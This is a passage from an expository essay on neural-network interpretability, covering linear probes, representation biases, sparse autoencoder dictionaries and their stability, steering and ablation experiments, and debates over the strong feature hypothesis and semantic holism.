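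On an earlier set of cartoon faces, a linear probe could decode a face's position, size and skin colour from a network with random weights, with R² above 0.85. Decoding the eyes and mouth well required training the network, since R² was at most 0.23 with random weights but between 0.67 and 0.99 with pretrained DINOv3. With two faces in an image, R² stayed below about 0.45 for every feature even with the pretrained network, so a single linear readout could not reliably tell one face's features from the other's.

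Kutluozen and colleagues warn that a feature coded faithfully along a curve also scores low. Suppose two units code head direction θ as (cos θ, sin θ), with all angles from −180° to 180° equally common. The two numbers determine the angle exactly, but forward R² for θ is only 0.61 and reverse R² only 0.30. If the researcher uses cos θ and sin θ as the latents instead, both scores are 1.

### Why simple features dominate

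Reverse R² measures how much of the activity a feature accounts for, which can differ from how much the feature matters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to output two yes-or-no features of its input. One was easy because a weighted sum of the inputs could compute it, and the other was highly nonlinear. The network classified both perfectly on new inputs, using a linear readout of its last hidden layer for each. Yet the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

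Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features learned first take up more of the activity. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A network can also compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, it can compute a XOR b from one unit for "a without b" and another for "b without a", or from units for "a or b" and "a and b". Mixing these solutions spreads the feature's variance over many dimensions, and little of it lies along the feature itself.

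The bias misleads methods that weight features by variance. In representational similarity analysis, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard task didn't look very similar to one another. If brains share this bias, two face patches could have similar tables of distances because both respond to a few simple features, even though they differ in the computations that matter for recognition.

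The forward probe is a better guide than the reverse one to whether the hard feature matters in Lampinen's network. A linear readout can recover the feature, as the network's own output layer does, whereas a reverse R² of about 0.05 would suggest that the feature hardly matters.

### Reasoning from success and from failure

A probe that works on held-out inputs establishes the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis for that feature, layer and kind of input, because it supplies the weights that make the claim true. How far it supports a stronger claim depends on how likely the probe would have been to succeed if that claim were false. Success is almost no evidence that training taught DINOv3 about simple shapes, because probes did equally well on a network with random weights, but it is good evidence that training taught it about the eyes and mouths of cartoon faces. Ravichander's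 and Elazar's results show that high scores are common for features a network doesn't need, so a high score is weak evidence that the network uses the feature, and a comparison with random weights can't settle whether it does.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. Researchers trained a network on the moves of the board game Othello, then used linear probes to predict whether each disc was black or white. The probes were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which seemed to show that the network encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues changed the labels to "belongs to the player whose turn it is" and "belongs to the opponent", and accuracy rose to 99%. The first probes had failed because the researchers trained them to predict the wrong feature. A disc's colour depends on both whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, in the same XOR pattern that prevented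 a linear probe from detecting the face in the two-unit example.

Superposition can also make a probe fail. In the earlier example, where a single unit carries x₁ − x₂, a linear probe for x₁ has an R² of only 0.5 if the features are independent and have equal variance, far below what the ReLU achieves for rare features. A probe can also do poorly because of how it was fitted. With a fixed penalty on large weights, probes of the random DINOv3 had an R² of 0.33 for the cartoon scenes, and a better choice of penalty doubled it.

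A model may use information that a linear probe can't find, because later layers can take nonlinear steps that the probe can't. Elazar and colleagues' claim that a model can't be using the information if a probe does no better than chance is therefore too strong. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. A linear probe would find nothing in the intermediate states, yet the calculation depends on the information in them. Such calculations are too slow for most purposes, which may be one reason brains and networks tend to use simpler formats.

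A linear probe's failure is most informative just before a linear output layer, because the network itself can only apply a linear readout from there. If the probe fails several layers earlier, it might only be because the network has not yet made the categories linearly separable.

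## Features found without labels, and tests by intervention

A linear probe can only find features that a researcher has thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels because they learn a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from a network's activations alone. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction might stand for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher runs many texts or pictures through a trained network and records the activation pattern **h** at one layer for each. A second, very wide network then re-describes every pattern in two steps:

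**z** = σ(W_enc **h** + **b**_enc)

**ĥ** = W_dec **z** + **b**_dec

The first step, the encoder, computes one number for every direction in the dictionary. The function σ is often a ReLU, so each direction is either off or active by some positive amount. The second step, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results. The directions are the columns of W_dec, and they usually far outnumber the layer's units.

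With so many directions available, the second network could simply copy its input, which would explain nothing. Training therefore puts a price on activity. In the standard version, the loss is the average over inputs of

‖**h** − **ĥ**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and λ sets the size of the penalty for using the dictionary. Other versions omit the penalty and keep only the *k* largest numbers in **z**, a method called TopK.

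In the earlier example of two units that carried three features, identity had the direction (1, 0), pose (0.6, 0.8) and lighting (0, 1). Suppose a dictionary contains exactly these directions and the units' activity is (0.6, 0.8). Pose at strength 1 reproduces this activity exactly, and so does identity at 0.6 plus lighting at 0.8. The penalty is λ for the first description and 1.4λ for the second, so training favours pose. That is correct if the head has turned, but wrong if a different person has appeared in different light. The method relies on such coincidences being rare.

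To name a direction, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. A dictionary may have millions of directions, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. The model then uses each description to predict which other texts will activate the direction, and the direction's interpretability score measures how well it predicts them. Researchers at Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to about 34 million directions for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and reported directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in computer code and sycophantic praise. But *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that a name obtained this way depends only on what activates the direction, not on what the direction does to the model's output.

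### What the method assumes

Sparse autoencoders rely on a form of the linear representation hypothesis in which every activation pattern is a sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary. Researchers usually also assume that each direction has one meaning that a person can understand. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate this assumption from the claims about structure. A dictionary may have more directions than the layer has units, with the directions nearly at right angles and only a few used at a time, even if none of them matches a human concept.

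Right angles between directions may matter less than they seem to. In *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, Costa and Tolooshams (2026) measure the interference between two directions by multiplying their overlap by how often both are active and by the average product of their strengths when they are. By this measure, two directions with an overlap of 0.6 don't interfere if they are never active together.

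Reconstructions also leave out things the network needs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million directions. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A larger dictionary would reduce the errors, but in the limit it would have one direction per input and be no easier to understand than a list of the inputs.

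### Whether the directions are the network's own

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that the directions a dictionary finds are not canonical units of analysis, because they change with the size of the dictionary. If a network computed with a fixed set of directions, different dictionaries for the same layer should find the same ones. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) gives an example of how the directions found can differ. Suppose a network codes coloured shapes with three directions for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary may instead learn nine directions, one for each combination, because this lowers the sparsity penalty. If the original directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the penalty for a red circle is 2λ when it is coded as "red" plus "circle", but only about 1.4λ when it is coded as a single direction.

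Paulo and Belrose kept the network, the data and the dictionary size the same, changed only the random numbers that training started from, and still got substantially different dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated this on a larger scale to find out which directions reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 directions, on the seventh layer of GPT-2, a small language model. They counted a direction as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees). They called a direction stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

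| Type of autoencoder | Directions active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each direction) | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The share of unstable directions varies greatly between types of autoencoder trained on the same layer, so much of the instability must come from the method. Even after training on ten times the usual amount of data, about 8% of the TopK directions were still unstable.

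Removing unstable directions also harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable directions to make up for their being active less often. Unstable directions tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader topics.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable directions nevertheless lie in much the same part of the activation space in every run. They suggest that the autoencoder finds the right region but divides it up differently each time, just as two people could draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. In a simulation with 100 known directions, 80 pointed anywhere in a 32-dimensional space and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only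 about a quarter of the time. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence from GPT-2 is less striking because the unstable directions there had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space's, and two regions that large would overlap a good deal anyway.

Stability did distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. When the researchers gave GPT-2 random weights, nearly all the stable directions disappeared, although many of those that remained still got high interpretability scores. A direction that returns in every run is therefore a better candidate for something the network learned than one with a convincing name. But stability doesn't prove that the network learned it, because 96 autoencoders with the same bias could all make the same mistake.

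### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested for such mistakes using artificial data whose true directions were known. They built activation patterns in 100 dimensions from 3,200 directions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true directions.

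Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with restricted ones on a middle layer of Google's Gemma 2. In the restricted ones, they froze either the dictionary or the encoder's weights at random values and trained the rest. In a less restrictive version, they let the directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

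The mildly handicapped autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.79 against 0.85 for variance explained, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when a single direction had to detect a concept such as a profession, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing facts. The fully frozen versions were clearly worse on some of these measures, with variance explained and the editing score both falling to about 0.6.

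The term "random baselines" makes the comparison sound more damaging than it is. This layer has 2,304 units, so a random direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature's direction. Training can raise that to about 0.6 even if the direction must keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder is also free to learn. Korznikov and colleagues rightly present their result as a criticism of the usual tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

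Their handicapped dictionaries would probably fail the stability test. If two runs start from unrelated random directions and both move as far as the handicap allows towards the same feature, the resulting directions typically have a similarity of about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the 0.7 that Gerasimov and colleagues require. About half of the TopK directions in GPT-2 pass, so they must have moved further from their starting points than the handicap allows. The two studies used different models, but this suggests that the stability test can detect learning that the standard scores miss.

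### What a name leaves out

A direction's name can mislead even if it fits everything that activates the direction, because the direction may miss other cases that fit the name. For example, a direction that responds only to requests for help with a crime may miss half of them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested for such gaps in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each direction in a dictionary of about a million, they showed a language model 15 passages that activated it, asked the model to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those activated the direction.

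Most of the 1,347 directions with high interpretability scores responded to more than half of the new passages, but 82 did not, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth. To check whether the passages themselves explained these failures, people compared them with the originals without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a direction "indistinguishable" from those that had activated it, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

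Only about 6% of the well-named directions were this insensitive. But the researchers had excluded nearly four-fifths of their sample because those directions were too rarely active or didn't respond to shortened passages. The remaining directions may be simpler than average. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. One cause is that a direction for mathematics can stop responding to algebra once the dictionary has a separate direction for algebra. A researcher who silenced the mathematics direction would then leave algebra untouched.

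In vision models, a feature's name must fit parts of a picture. Chiaburu and colleagues had a language model read captions for the patches of several pictures, guess what a direction responded to, and predict its activity in the patches of other pictures. They scored the direction by the accuracy of these predictions and checked the score in a study with human participants. Across three vision models and three sets of photographs, the usual measures of interpretability correlated neither with this score nor with one another. A dictionary that scores well on one measure may therefore score poorly on another, so a single measure doesn't settle whether the dictionary is interpretable.

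### Changing the activity

The remaining test is to change the activity along a direction and see how the output changes. Researchers can remove the direction's contribution, increase it, or replace the direction's value with its value from another input. For example, to change a model's output about Paris, they can replace some of the numbers in **z** for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and use the decoder to turn the result back into an activation pattern. After a successful edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

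As in the experiments on monkeys' judgements of motion, a selective change like this is better evidence than a general loss of performance. It supports the claim that activity along the direction can affect the output in the way the direction's name suggests, but it doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction. Ronge and colleagues adopt a definition on which part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept occurs in the input and if manipulating it changes the concept's role in the output. This definition covers information and use, but doesn't specify what would make the activity an error.

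One reason is an effect that Makelov, Lange and Nanda described in 2023. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 if a face is present and −1 if not, but no later stage uses it. The second controls the output, but is 0 for every ordinary input. An experimenter takes the activity along the direction (1, 1) from a picture with a face and puts it into a picture without one. This adds (1, 1) to the state (−1, 0) and gives (0, 1). The output changes because the edit has carried information from the first unit into the second, which is normally inactive. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that the network normally uses this direction to detect faces. Editing each unit separately would reveal the mistake, because neither edit would change the output. The first unit has no effect on later stages, and the second is 0 for both pictures. In a large network, the experimenter can remove the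 part of the direction that has no effect on later layers and check whether the edit still works.

An edit can also have too little effect because later components compensate for it. This happened in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Rushing and Nanda removed attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model. If a head normally adds 3 to the score of the correct word, and later components add 2 more than usual when it is missing, removing it lowers the score by only 1. Because the compensation is uneven, even a ranking of components by the damage their removal causes may be wrong. Measuring the later components during the experiment shows how much of the effect they have cancelled.

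Adding a direction to a network's activity, often called steering, can create states that never occur naturally, as an electrode can in a brain. In Anthropic's demonstration, raising the direction for transport infrastructure to five times its normal maximum changed advice to walk to the shop into advice to walk across the bridge. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, notes that steering has noticeable effects only at levels the direction would not usually reach, and that it often breaks the model.

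Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with public dictionaries for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. They could extract directions and steer the model with them, but the effects depended on the layer, the steering strength and the context, and directions with similar themes were hard to tell apart. A few successful examples are therefore poor evidence about the dictionary as a whole. The findings don't refute Anthropic's original examples, because Ronge and colleagues didn't have access to Anthropic's own model.

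### Selective units and performance

Researchers had a similar dispute about single units before sparse autoencoders became popular. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues removed units from image classifiers one at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that they found little relationship between how selective a unit was for one category and how much removing it reduced accuracy.

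*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Removing a unit that responds to beds hardly changes overall accuracy, but selective units are crucial for recognising particular categories. Both results can be right because overall accuracy is an average across all categories. In a network with 1,000 equally common categories, losing 50 percentage points of accuracy on beds alone lowers overall accuracy by 0.05 points.

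The number of units removed also matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes experiments in which removing many units together suggested that selectivity helps, although removing them one at a time had not. Perhaps other units can compensate when only one is missing. Donnelly and Roegiest found no clear effect on performance even when they removed the unit that tracked sentiment in Amazon reviews.

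Removing units from a finished network also can't show whether it needed to learn selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos therefore changed the training objective to encourage or discourage selectivity. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they found that selectivity is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient for good performance, and later work found that removing selective units does more harm early in training than late. Hu and colleagues cite Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) for the continuing view that selectivity predicts a unit's importance poorly. (Ratan Murty is an author of both papers.) The same caution applies to directions, because how easily a direction can be named may not indicate how much it matters.

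### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, chose directions by their effects rather than by what activates them. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how activity in a layer affects the words the model eventually produces, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when each activation changes slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*, explains that the lens picks out concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of representations the J-space and compare it with the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small part of the brain's activity available for report and deliberate reasoning.

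The evidence is strongest that the model uses J-space patterns. The researchers report that once the pattern for "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When they blocked the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost more complex abilities. This loss is unlikely to be just general damage from blocking a large part of the activity, because J-space patterns are smaller than many others.

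The lens also has an advantage over a probe on format, because its weights come from the average effect of activity on the network's own later stages, whereas a probe learns its weights from a researcher's labels. But an average effect can be wrong in every context. If later stages pass on a signal fully in half of all contexts and block it in the rest, the average effect is one half, although the effect in each context is either full or zero. The information condition is easy to meet, since the J-space changes with the text.

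It is harder to show that the pattern can be in error. If a question is about Belgium but the J-space contains "France", and the model answers "Paris" as a result, the internal state was mistaken by the standard of the task. But if an experimenter inserted "France", the wrong answer would show that the pattern controls the output more than it would show that the model made an error. It is also unclear whether the pattern is about the country or the word. The model's use of it to recall a currency suggests that it does more than prepare the model to output the word "France", but everything the model has learned about currencies may have come from text.

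Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment, including two who developed global workspace theory, Dehaene and Naccache. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), they say that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a review than an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and adds that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

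### Whether a complete list of features would be enough

Some researchers hope to list every feature in a model and check whether each is safe. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues that this plan depends on a "strong feature hypothesis" that directions represent all or nearly all the features a network uses, and that each direction, taken alone, has a meaning people can understand. He accepts that many features are directions but doubts both parts of the hypothesis.

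He argues against the second part by pointing to variables that are used only inside a computation. A program may count how many times it has repeated a step, and a network could keep a similar count along one direction. The count corresponds to nothing in the input or output, so looking at the texts that activate the direction would reveal little. The meaning of a direction may also vary with the circuit that uses it.

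Against the first part, Smith borrows Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A chess player who knows how knights move may only be disposed to move them correctly, without looking up a stored rule. Similarly, AlphaZero may prefer one move to another after searching 200 moves ahead, without any internal state that represents the reason. However, the search is a separate part of AlphaZero's program, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search inside a language model. The example shows that a system can act on something it doesn't explicitly represent, but not how often networks do so. If they do it often, even a perfect dictionary would miss much of the networks' knowledge, because that knowledge would be in the weights and not in any activation pattern.

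One reader replied that existing methods can't distinguish a false hypothesis from a true one whose directions are unintelligible. Another argued that we should expect directions wherever a network has to make a decision, because a flat boundary has a single direction perpendicular to it. Smith considers this an empirical question. He noted in 2024 that the strong hypothesis seems to predict a true set of directions on which good enough dictionaries should converge, and that he knew of no evidence for it even in small artificial examples. Gerasimov and colleagues have since found convergence for about half of a TopK dictionary, but only between dictionaries of the same size. The evidence for the prediction is therefore better than Smith feared, but doesn't confirm it.

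### Meaning from parts or from neighbours

Dictionaries also figure in a debate about holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Grindrod and colleagues had argued that language models embody this view, because they place words in a space where similar meanings lie close together. Fodor and Lepore objected to earlier versions of holism, arguing that two words may be close in one space and far apart in another, and that nothing determines which space is right. Grindrod and colleagues answer that two spaces capture the same meaning for a word to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both, whatever its position in each.

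Sparse autoencoders suggest an alternative to holism, in which the meaning of "king" is a sum of parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader". Grindrod concludes that holism still holds, provided that the features are countable. That condition isn't trivially met, because directions can split as a dictionary grows, which makes them hard to count.

The evidence on stability helps the holist somewhat. The neighbours of "king" in a layer stay the same whichever dictionary a researcher trains, whereas the parts a dictionary divides it into may change. But differences between dictionaries don't prove that there are no parts, and the stable directions are reasonable candidates for them. Distances also depend on how the researcher measures them, and they tend to reflect the features that are easiest for a network to compute.

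The two pictures may be less opposed than they look. Even if the representation of "king" contains a part that researchers label "royal", something has to make that part about royalty. In a model trained only on text, the obvious candidates are its relations to the words that activate it and the words it makes more likely, which are the kind of relations holists have in mind.
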